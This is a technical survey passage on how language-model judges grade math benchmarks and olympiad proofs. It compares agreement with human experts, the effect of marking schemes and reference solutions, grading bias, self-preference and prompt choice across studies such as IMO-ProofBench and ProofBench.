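The judge for IMO-AnswerBench is AnswerAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with fixed instructions. It gets the problem, the candidate solution and the correct answer. It has to find the solution's final answer and decide whether that answer is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. Luong and colleagues instruct it to ignore the reasoning, to try to prove that the answers are the same before concluding that they differ, and to fail any solution without a clear final answer.

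Ordinary software can do part of this job. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can confirm that $n(n+1)/2$ equals $n^2/2 + n/2$. But if the correct answer is $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$ and the model writes "all real numbers except −4", a parser built for interval notation will reject the model's answer, even though both describe the same set. Some benchmarks avoid this by using only problems whose answers are numbers or other objects that SymPy can represent, which rules out many good problems.

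Luong and colleagues compared AnswerAutoGrader with experts on 800 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The judge accepted 517 of the 525 answers the experts considered correct and one of the 275 they considered wrong, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.98. The nine errors would lower the two models' measured accuracy from 65.6% to 64.8%, which is too little to matter for most comparisons.

The judge's accuracy is partly due to the team having rewritten many of the problems to make the answers easy to compare. In one problem, the original task was to find all integers with a certain property, and the answer was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". In the rewritten version, the task is to count such integers from 2 to 2000, and the answer is 1009. A judge would probably make more mistakes on the original wording.

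Until August 2026, MathArena, the evaluation platform that *Beyond Benchmarks* describes, checked final answers with a parser built on SymPy. If the parser could not read an answer, the tested model had to restate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, almost never put its answer in the required box, however detailed the instructions were. A model judge also checked the answers, and people reviewed every case where the two disagreed, which was fewer than 1% of answers. The parser needed more and more manual help as the problems got harder, so Dekoninck and colleagues replaced it with a model judge. They tested the new judge on all earlier editions of ArXivMath, their set of final-answer questions from recent research papers, and it agreed with the ground truth on 99.65% of responses. The ground truth presumably came from the older procedure, so this figure would not reflect errors that the parser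 and the earlier judge shared.

The choice of judge matters little here because the correct answer is already in the prompt. The judge only has to compare two short expressions, which even a model that could never solve the problem can often do. In *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems, a small judge trained from the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B ranked the tested models in the same order as GPT-4o did. Both judges had reference answers. Their matching rankings don't establish how often either judge was right. Without the correct answer, the task is much harder. In *LiveBench* (2024), a model judge without an answer key graded GPT-4 Turbo's and Claude 3 Opus's answers to contest problems, and its error rates were far too high to be useful.

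A cheaper arrangement is to run a parser first and call the judge only when the parser finds a mismatch. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) did this with Llama 3 70B, another open-weight model, and reports more than 95% agreement with a manual check of 100 verdicts. That is lower than the figures above, but the judge saw only the answers that the parser had failed to match. If a tenth of all answers reach such a judge and it gets 5% of those wrong, it misjudges only 0.5% of all answers. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a similar check in which the judge reconsiders answers that a SymPy-based checker has marked wrong. This second stage can only raise scores, because it can restore credit for correct answers in an unusual form but can't catch wrong answers that the checker has accepted.

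### Judging what a response claims

The responses in BrokenArXiv, MathArena's test with false statements, are long and about research mathematics, but judging them is easy too, because any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong. The judge gives 0 points if the response claims a proof, 1 if it changes the statement without saying so, 2 if it admits that it changed the statement or that its proof is incomplete, and 3 if it says that the statement is false.

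To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Dekoninck and colleagues had three stronger models regrade the responses to the September 2026 edition, which their usual judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had graded. Opus 5.5 agreed with the original grade on 98.3% of responses, Gemini 4 Argon on 97.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 96.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also took the test and scored 26.7%, the lowest of the eleven models tested. It often went along with false statements, but it could still recognise when another model had claimed to prove one.

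The judges also showed little sign of self-preference. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own responses 82.4%, slightly less than the 82.7% that each of the other judges gave them. Gemini 4 Argon gave itself 53.8%, and the others gave it between 51.5% and 53.5%.

*BrokenMath* (2025), an older test with false statements, produced a similar result. Replacing its judge, GPT-5-mini, with the less accurate Grok 4 Fast left the models' scores basically identical.

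Muse Spark Open was an exception on BrokenArXiv. It scored 27.0% with the original judge and between 32.1% and 34.6% with the other three, while no other model's score changed by more than 2.3 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, Muse Spark Open moved from tenth place to eighth. Dekoninck and colleagues read its responses and found that some were ambiguous or incomplete, so the judges had to decide what they claimed. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores differed most from the original judge's, but the correlation between the two sets of model scores was still 0.994, despite the 7.5-point shift for Muse Spark Open.

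### Average scores over many proofs

A correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct proof. One problem in IMO-ProofBench asks for all strictly increasing functions $g$ from the real numbers onto the real numbers that satisfy $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form $ax+b$, found that $g(x)=5x$ works, and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, and AnswerAutoGrader would accept it. But o3 never ruled out nonlinear functions, so Luong and colleagues say the solution would earn little or nothing at the IMO.

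They therefore built a separate judge, ProofAutoGrader, to grade the reasoning. It is also Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it receives a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem and must give 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. IMO-ProofBench has 30 basic problems and 30 advanced ones. The advanced set contains 18 new problems by IMO medallists, six reworded from IMO 2024 and six from USAMO 2025. Experts and ProofAutoGrader both graded 840 solutions, one from each of 14 public systems for each of the 60 problems.

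For each system, Luong and colleagues averaged the experts' grades and the judge's grades separately. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages, which would be 1 if the points lay exactly on a rising straight line, was 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced one. Each average covers 30 proofs, so a proof that the judge graded too generously could offset one that it graded too harshly.

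A small made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose three models each write four proofs:

| Model | Human grades | Judge's grades | Human average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 1, 7, 0 | 1, 0, 7, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Y | 7, 0, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 7, 1 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Z | 7, 7, 6, 1 | 7, 6, 7, 0 | 5.25 | 5.00 |

The judge gives the same grade as the humans on only four of the twelve proofs. It gives 0 to a perfect proof by model Y and 7 to a worthless one. Its correlation with the humans is 0.58 across the twelve proofs and 0.99 across the three averages, and its averages rank the models correctly.

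Luong and colleagues describe two real grading mistakes that would offset each other in the same way. One proof concerned four positive numbers with $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$. The candidate solution combined this with the standard inequality $x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$ and wrongly concluded that $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$. For the numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1, both starting inequalities hold, but the conclusion would require 25.3 to be at least 100. The experts gave the proof 0 points. ProofAutoGrader gave it 7 and called it "complete, correct, and fully rigorous", although it had the reference solution and a warning about proofs that only appear correct.

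In the other mistake, ProofAutoGrader graded a geometry solution too harshly. The solution used an approach that was in neither the reference solution nor the marking scheme, and its key lemma left out a necessary condition. With the condition added, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works, so the human grade was 6. ProofAutoGrader gave 0 because the lemma was false as written. The judge was badly wrong about both proofs, yet its average across them is 3.5, close to the human average of 3.

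The most common errors were less serious. Over the 840 solutions, ProofAutoGrader disagreed with the experts most often about whether a solution was incorrect or partial. Its scale gives these 0 points and 1 point, so the disagreements barely affect an average.

If the judge's errors on different proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.37 points. That is about 5% of the maximum score, whereas the 14 systems' human scores on the advanced set ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%. But averaging over more proofs doesn't remove systematic errors. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader tends to overestimate scores, and the correlation can't reveal general leniency. A bias that favours some systems over others is worse, since it can change the ranking. *U-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of university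 mathematics, found that judges tended to be more accurate on solutions by Llama models than on those by Qwen models.

The 0.93 on the advanced set is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two Google systems were far ahead of the rest. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard at IMO 2025 scored 65.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 37.6%. The other twelve systems scored below 25%. A judge that scored the top two correctly and gave each of the other twelve their average, 11.8%, would have a correlation of 0.90 with the experts. The 0.93 is therefore compatible with the judge distinguishing quite poorly among most of the systems. The correlation of 0.87 on a larger pool of 170 internal Google systems is more convincing evidence that the judge's averages are informative, though many systems could still be misranked.

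This matters most when systems' scores are close. On the advanced set, one worthless proof that receives full marks raises a system's score by 3.3 points. By late November 2025, six systems, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had scores between 17.6% and 20.5% on Luong and colleagues' human-graded leaderboard. A single wrong grade by a judge could have moved the lowest of these past the highest. Luong and colleagues used expert grades for all their main proof results and recommend ProofAutoGrader as a supplement to human checking.

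### Single proofs without a reference

IMO-GradingBench measures how well a judge grades individual proofs. It contains 1,000 solutions to the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, written by internal models that Google tested while preparing for IMO 2025. Experts graded each solution from 0 to 7, and Luong and colleagues sorted the grades into four categories: correct (7), almost (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). They chose the solutions to make the categories roughly equal in size, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

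The judge sees only the problem and the candidate solution, and assigns the solution to one of the four categories. Accuracy is the share of solutions it assigns to the right category. For the mean error, the categories count as 7, 6, 1 or 0 points, and the error is the average difference from the human grade, as a percentage of the seven available points. The last column gives the mean error in points.

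| Judge | Accuracy | Mean error | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% | 1.3 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 47.3% | 25.2% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% | 2.1 |

These models all date from 2025, so the table does not show what judges of late 2026 can do. The figures are averages of four runs, except for the two Deep Think systems, which had one run each. The margin of error for accuracy is at least 3 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 10 points below o3, which is harder to attribute to chance.

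A judge that called every solution "partial" would have a mean error of about 43%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than that, but many of its mistakes must have been serious. Confusing "correct" with "almost", or "partial" with "incorrect", usually produces an error of about one point. If all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes had been of this kind, its mean error would have been below 1 point, but it was 2.1. Luong and colleagues do not break down the mistakes on this benchmark by category, but the arithmetic suggests that between a quarter and a third of its grades put a mostly wrong proof in the upper two categories or a nearly complete one in the lower two. For the gold-medal version of Deep Think, the same calculation gives about 10% to 16%. This explains how Deep Think had the lowest mean error even though o3 chose the right category more often.

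Self-preference may have contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor result, since Google's models wrote the solutions. But the two Deep Think systems are also Google's and did much better, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the disagreement about neighbouring categories probably has little to do with mathematical ability. On IMO-ProofBench, a solution normally earns the "partial" grade only for progress that the marking scheme names. On IMO-GradingBench, the judge has no marking scheme, and its instructions describe a partial solution as partly correct with significant errors or omissions. A judge could therefore identify every error in a failed proof and still have no way to determine whether a useful observation in it was worth a point.

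Luong and colleagues give two reasons why the results look so much worse here than for ProofAutoGrader: the grades are not averaged over 30 problems, and the judge has neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. The mix of solutions also differs. Most systems earned few points on the advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, so many of the solutions graded there were clear failures, whereas about half of those in IMO-GradingBench are correct or almost correct. Luong and colleagues did not test ProofAutoGrader or the judges in the table both with and without a reference solution and marking scheme, so their results can't show how much either would help Gemini 2.5 Pro grade single proofs.

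## ProofBench: what the judge model contributes and what the marking scheme contributes

A marking scheme can halve a judge's average error and bring a mediocre judge close to the best one. Ma and colleagues measured this in the October 2025 paper that introduced ProofBench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Unlike Luong and colleagues, they tested the same judges on the same proofs with and without aids such as a marking scheme.

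ProofBench has 145 problems from the 2022 to 2025 editions of the IMO, the USAMO, the Putnam, the tests that select the US team for the IMO, the Asia Pacific olympiad and the European Girls' olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and five experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The average grade was 2.41, so a judge that gave every proof 0 would have a mean error of 2.41 points, and a useful judge needs a clearly smaller error.

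### Marking schemes written by a model

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from each problem and its official solutions. It was instructed to list checkpoints that earn points, trivial observations that earn none, and point deductions, and to assign at least four of the seven points to the main idea. If a problem had several known solutions, the scheme could list separate checkpoints for each, and the grader would count only the route with the highest total.

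Two experts rated trial schemes from 0 to 3 and preferred Gemini's to o3's. In a second round of 36 problems, both experts gave 35 of the schemes at least a 2, meaning mostly correct. They also found that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma and that most followed the official solution too closely. For one problem, the contest's own scheme gave points according to how strong a bound a contestant proved, while the model's scheme gave them for steps of the official proof. A contestant who proved a weaker bound in another way could lose points that the contest would have given.

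*QED-Nano* used the same method, with Gemini 3 Pro, to write marking schemes for about 5,000 training problems. Dekoninck and colleagues, however, found that their initial schemes for USAMO 2026 were inadequate for several problems, and they heavily revised most of the schemes by hand.

### The judge model and the aids

The table gives each judge's mean error in points. The 95% margins for the closed models and DeepSeek-R1 range from ±0.12 to ±0.26 points.

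| Judge | Weights | No aids | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | closed | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | closed | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
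| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 3.95 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

Without aids, half of these judges were less accurate than a judge that gave every proof 0 points. The marking scheme helped all of them, and most of the weaker reasoning models more than the stronger ones. It reduced o3's error by 0.61 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 1.54, and DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was more accurate than o3 without one. Among the six reasoning models (all but GPT-4o and Llama), the errors of the best and worst differed by 1.16 points without aids and by 0.33 with the scheme.

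Ma and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the choice of model matters far more than the aids. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 reduces the error by 1.32 points when neither has aids and by 0.76 points when both have the marking scheme, about as much as adding the scheme does. Among the reasoning models, the choice of model matters less than whether the judge has a scheme.

They also conclude that open-weight models lag substantially behind closed ones as judges. That is clearly true of Llama 3.1 70B, but Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were within about 0.3 points of o3 when all three were given only the marking scheme. Newer open-weight models are cheap to use on this benchmark. In 2026, Grayzel ran three of them on all 435 proofs for $2.74 in total, with reference solutions but no marking schemes, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 to 0.73 on pass or fail.

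The bias figures show what kind of error the marking scheme removes. The table also gives Kendall's tau, the rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' orderings of the three proofs for each problem.

| Judge | Bias, no aids | Bias, scheme | Bias, both | Tau, no aids | Tau, scheme | Tau, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.38 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | −0.18 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
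| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.31 | +0.76 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.15 | +0.63 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.42 | +0.73 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.00 | +1.82 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The mean error is the average number of points given in excess plus the average number wrongly withheld, and the bias is the first minus the second. The two averages therefore follow from the published figures:

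$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{mean error} + \text{bias}}{2}, \qquad \text{withheld} = \frac{\text{mean error} - \text{bias}}{2}$$

Compared with the experts' marks, o3 without aids gave 1.30 points too many per proof and withheld 0.38. With both aids, the excess fell to 0.48, while the points withheld rose slightly to 0.49.

o3's ranking of the proofs improved much less, with tau rising only from 0.44 to 0.50. GPT-4o with both aids ranked proofs almost as well as o3, although its mean error was more than twice as large. A group that only needs to rank several proofs of the same problem could therefore use a judge whose grades are too inaccurate to serve as scores.

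Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made all six judges in this table more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. For o3, which had been too harsh with the scheme alone, this brought the bias almost to zero. Every other judge's mean error went up, so the best setup for o3 is not a safe default for other models.

### Whose marking scheme?

The experts graded with the same schemes that the judges received. A judge could therefore agree with them partly because it had been given their conventions about partial credit, and such agreement would not be evidence that it can find errors. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference solution and a newly written scheme. Its mean error was 0.96 points with the original scheme, 1.16 with a new scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.20 with a new scheme by o3, and 1.33 with the reference solution alone. Adding either new scheme to the reference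 solution therefore reduced the error by less than half as much as adding the original scheme did.

On a new benchmark with model-written schemes and no human grades, the error will probably be closer to 1.2 than to 0.96, even if the schemes are just as good. The experts could also look at an AI-generated judgment while grading, which may have moved their grades towards the models' grades.

### Why judges without aids are too generous

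Ma and colleagues compared o3's grades with and without aids. Without aids, o3 gave the higher grade on more than 60% of the proofs. On average, it gave 1.7 points more to proofs that received 0 to 2 points with aids, and 0.8 points less to proofs that received 5 to 7. Some of this pattern would appear even if the aids did nothing, because grouping proofs by one noisy grade makes a second noisy grade look less extreme.

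Their comparison by problem is more convincing. Without aids, o3 gave 1.4 points more than it did with them on problems it had failed to solve, and 0.9 points less on problems it had solved. A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble telling how far a partial argument gets, and seems to rely on how it reads instead. In one proof of Problem B5 from the 2022 Putnam, the key inequality fails for some values. With aids, o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements and found that 80% were polished but had fundamental errors.

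The same weakness was worse on proofs by two small models, Qwen3-4B and R1-Qwen3-8B. About 70% of these proofs earned 0 points, and the average grade was 0.85, so a judge that always gave 0 would have been off by 0.85 points on average. Without aids, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse, with average errors of 1.76 and 3.65 points. Both aids together reduced o3's error to 0.49.

### Instructions, stages and repeated grading

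Ma and colleagues then kept both aids and varied the instructions. The flexible version let the judge give equivalent credit to other valid approaches, the strict version had it penalise any departure from the scheme, and the basic version gave little guidance.

| Judge | Flexible | Strict | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.42 |

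They suggest that strong models can apply a marking scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer rules. A simpler explanation is that the strict instructions lowered every judge's average grade by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with the flexible ones, which helped the two judges that had been too generous and hurt o3, whose bias had been zero. All three judges ordered the proofs best with the flexible instructions. Tau was 0.50 for o3 with the flexible instructions and 0.46 with the strict ones, and 0.53 and 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

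Splitting the grading into stages did little to improve it. In one design, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a grade. This lowered o4-mini's mean error from 1.37 to 1.25 and raised its tau from 0.48 to 0.50, but it raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.07 and lowered its tau from 0.50 to 0.44. In the other design, the judge graded the proof, criticised its own grading and then gave a final verdict. The additional calls barely changed the error, which went from 1.11 to 1.06 for o3 and from 1.40 to 1.42 for o4-mini.

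ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, is the simplest of the good configurations. It runs o3 five times with the reference solution, the marking scheme and the flexible instructions, and takes the median of the five grades. Single runs had an average error of 0.98, and the median brought this down to 0.93. Taking the mean of the five grades gave a slightly larger error, 0.94, but ordered the proofs better, with a tau of 0.58 compared with 0.54 for the median. (Ospanov and colleagues later tested ProofGrader alongside their own method, MABGrader.)

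ProofGrader's grade was within one point of the experts' grade on 77.7% of the proofs. When it was off by more, it was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. It gave too much credit to some proofs whose layout matched the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. It gave too little to some correct proofs that began with a failed attempt, whereas the experts graded the final argument. In one geometry solution, it treated all the steps after a single mislabelled point as unproved.

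As in the Open Proof Corpus, judges had the most trouble with their own family's proofs. With both aids and a single run, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each had their largest mean error on proofs they had written themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 1.62 points on its own proofs and by about 1.2 on the others. o3 was more accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs than on any others, so those proofs weren't simply harder to grade. In both datasets, the errors could be in either direction.

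### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

For a practical test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. Each judge then had to choose one proof per problem, and its result was the average human grade of its choices. Always choosing the proof with the highest human grade would give 4.62 points. ProofGrader reached 4.14, and a simple pass/fail judge, also running on o3, reached 2.48. ProofGrader thus closed 78% of the gap between the pass/fail judge and the human choice:

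$$\frac{4.14 - 2.48}{4.62 - 2.48} = 0.78$$

The pass/fail judge did only slightly better than the average of all the candidates. It can't rank proofs that receive the same verdict, and in this test the original order broke the ties. If it passed five proofs, it chose the first of them, whether that proof deserved 7 points or 4. On a hard problem it might fail all 16, and then it chose the first proof on the list. In an example from Ma and colleagues, experts gave a proof for Problem 4 of IMO 2025 a grade of 6. The judge with the full scale agreed, but the pass/fail judge rejected the proof because of one incorrect inequality and a false side claim.

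The gap between 2.48 and 4.14 reflects more than the grading scale, because ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, while the pass/fail judges had at most a reference solution. A pass/fail judge can also break ties by grading each proof many times and comparing the shares of passes. The test counts partial credit, which matters less to someone who only wants complete proofs. With 29 problems, choosing a proof that scores 7 instead of one that scores 0 on a single problem would raise a judge's average by 0.24 points.

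ProofGrader also beat two methods that compared proofs in pairs. For 16 proofs, ProofGrader makes 80 calls, while a full tournament needs 120 comparisons and a single knockout needs 15. Only the full tournament therefore fits Ma and colleagues' description of such methods as much more expensive. Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues later got good results by using a knockout to shorten the list of proofs and repeated grading to choose from it.

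### Building a marking scheme from reference solutions

*RefGrader* (Hamed Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) helps to settle whether a marking scheme is useful when the human graders did not use it. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on two sets of human-graded solutions. The first contained Gemini's own solutions to 90 IMO shortlist problems, graded on a four-point scale. The second came from MathArena's tests on IMO and USAMO 2025, with most of the zero-point solutions removed to balance the grades.

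Given only the problem and the solution, the judge could separate complete solutions from incomplete ones quite well. But it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, so it could not distinguish a little progress from none. Its mean errors were 2.32 points on the MathArena solutions and 1.76 on the shortlist solutions. Giving every solution the average grade would have produced smaller errors, 1.87 and 1.68.

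The remedy was a workflow of five calls. The model groups known solutions from an online forum by approach, finds the group closest to the candidate solution, breaks that approach into its main steps, divides seven points among them, and grades the candidate. A three-call version leaves out the marking scheme and grades with only the matching reference solution. The "milestone" version gives points for intermediate results instead of for following particular steps.

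| Method | Mean error, MathArena | QWK, MathArena | Mean error, shortlist | QWK, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference only | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| With marking scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| With milestone scheme | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

The marking scheme again helped much more than the reference solution, even though the human graders had not used the scheme. So the benefit that Ma and colleagues measured can't come only from the judge and the graders sharing conventions. More computation doesn't explain it either, because averaging repeated runs of the one-call judge didn't consistently improve the results.

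The *RefGrader* result is consistent with the ProofBench finding that stages hardly help, because the useful stages in *RefGrader* produce a marking scheme, and the judges in the ProofBench experiment already had one. A group can also reduce the extra work by preparing the scheme for each known approach once and reusing it, which leaves two calls per candidate solution.

### One prompt for every judge

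Many comparisons of judges give every model the same prompt, but in the ProofBench results the gap between judges, and sometimes their ranking, depended on which prompt was used. With both aids, o3's mean error was 0.38 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's under the flexible instructions and 0.14 points lower under the strict ones. o4-mini was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without aids, but less accurate with the marking scheme alone.

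*Mixture of Graders* extends the question to individual problems, comparing 13 grading strategies, from a single direct grade to a debate between models, on IMO-GradingBench and on 1,000 solutions to 500 Putnam problems. The best strategy for a problem, chosen with hindsight, differed from the best fixed strategy in 76% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and only chance separated them, the best one would differ from any fixed choice about 92% of the time.

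Better evidence that some problems call for a different strategy comes from a small model that the researchers trained to choose a strategy for each problem. It used the problem and its reference solution, but no grades for that problem. On the Putnam solutions, it beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge they tested and cut the mean squared error by up to 27.8%.

A group that has to use one strategy could reasonably choose a single call that explicitly compares the candidate with the reference solution. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, which used the same two benchmarks, this was among the three best strategies for all five judges, while debate and other multi-call methods consistently did worse than simpler ones.

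A comparison under one fixed prompt therefore ranks combinations of judge and prompt. It can make an open-weight judge look worse than it is if the prompt suits the frontier judge or omits a marking scheme that the group would have in practice. A fairer test would choose each judge's instructions using a separate set of human-graded solutions, then compare the judges on new problems with the aids the group will have.

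## Judging proofs without a reference solution

If a model proves something new, there is no reference solution to give the judge, and any marking scheme would be guesswork. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested judges without either aid. Each judge was given only the problem and the proof, and had to label the proof correct or incorrect and explain why. The frontier judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort. The open-weight judges were GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5, with 35 and 122 billion.

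Naik and colleagues used proofs from three human-graded sets. For IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench, they counted only a grade of 7 as correct. The third set, ProofArena, already had pass or fail labels. It consists of the 204 proofs from 2025 contests on which Mahdavi and colleagues had tested their trained judge. Naik and colleagues also used three prompts. The first asks only for a careful analysis and a verdict, the second has the judge apply a general points rubric, and the third is the strict prompt that Mahdavi and colleagues had used. Every judge graded every proof three times with each prompt.

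### Accuracy and consistency

Averaged over datasets and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, the worst open-weight judge, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, the best frontier judge. The typical gap between open-weight and frontier judges was smaller. On average, open-weight judges accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than frontier judges did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Averaging these two differences gives a gap of 6 or 7 points in balanced accuracy.

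Nearly all of that gap comes from the open-weight judges accepting flawed proofs more often, which inflates benchmark scores. In a batch of 100 proofs of which 90 are flawed, they would pass about 12 more flawed proofs than the frontier judges.

The groups differed more in self-consistency, where the open-weight judges were up to about 25% behind. Even the least consistent frontier judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, was about 7.6% ahead of the most consistent open-weight one, Qwen3.5-122B. With its best prompt, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times on 76.8% of the ProofBench proofs. On the other 23.2%, the verdicts split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed. The chance that a rerun changes the verdict on a given proof is therefore

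$$0.232 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 15\%.$$

Naik and colleagues suggest that frontier models are more consistent because they undergo more post-training, which tends to narrow the range of a model's outputs. They did not test this explanation. Higher reasoning effort also made judges more consistent.

### What the strict prompt did

The strict prompt tells the judge to work through the proof step by step without filling any gaps itself. It lowered balanced accuracy the most, with a loss of 27.3% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Most judges accepted almost no flawed proofs with this prompt, so the loss came from rejecting correct ones. If the 27.3% is in percentage points, GPT-5.2's acceptance rate for correct proofs must have fallen by at least 54.6 points, because that rate makes up half of balanced accuracy.

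Naik and colleagues think that a judge working step by step may overlook something elsewhere in the proof that resolves an apparent problem. Another likely reason is that the prompt sets a higher standard than the human graders did. A judge could follow the prompt perfectly and still reject a proof that earned 7 points despite a small gap. GPT-OSS-120B had also rejected many correct proofs when Mahdavi and colleagues gave it this prompt.

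This also affects the overall averages, because the strict prompt accounts for a third of each judge's average. A 27-point loss on that prompt lowers the average by about 9 points. GPT-5.2 lost the most, so the open-weight judges look closer to it in the averages than they would if each judge used its best prompt.

### How judges come to accept flawed proofs

Naik and colleagues read the explanations that judges gave for accepting flawed proofs and found two recurring failures in all the models. Their examples of both failures come from GPT-OSS-120B with the simple prompt.

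In one example, the proof combined inequalities invalidly, much like the four-number proof that ProofAutoGrader had passed. GPT-OSS-120B repeated the invalid step in its own analysis and judged it valid. In the other, the proof left out part of a case analysis. GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing argument and accepted the proof as if that argument had been there.

These failures could mean that the model can't recognise the errors, or that the simple prompt doesn't make it look for them. To find out which, Naik and colleagues took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini, given the reference solution and marking scheme, described the error in each flawed proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt led that model to the right error. A separate call to GPT-OSS-120B compared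 each objection with GPT-5 Mini's description.

The search produced 12 prompts. One has the judge test every stated lemma on small counterexamples. Another, which exposed the invalid inequality, has it check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The "Proof Repair" prompt makes use of the judge's tendency to fill gaps. It tells the judge to attempt a repair and to reject the proof if it needs specific changes. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified the incomplete case analysis.

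Using all the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, though elsewhere the paper gives the number it missed as five instead of three. No single prompt came close, and even with the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", the model found only 108. Naik and colleagues conclude that small open-weight models can identify errors reliably if given a varied set of prompts.

The evidence is much weaker for Qwen3.5-35B. With the same prompts, it reported errors in 90 of the 140 proofs, and 84.6% of its objections matched GPT-5 Mini's description, so it found the right error in about 76 proofs, or 54%. GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 proofs, and 85.4% of its objections matched, so it found the right error in about 117.

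Some of the 12 prompts are also closely tailored to the proofs used in the search, although Claude Code had instructions to keep them general. For example, the lemma-checking prompt contains a warning about claims on splitting a tree (a connected network without loops) by removing one edge, along with a counterexample. The score of 137 out of 140 was measured on the training data, and performance on new problems would probably be lower.

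The descriptions of the errors are another weak point, because Naik and colleagues checked only 15 of them by hand. Even if all 15 were right, it would be statistically plausible for as many as 18% of the rest to be wrong.

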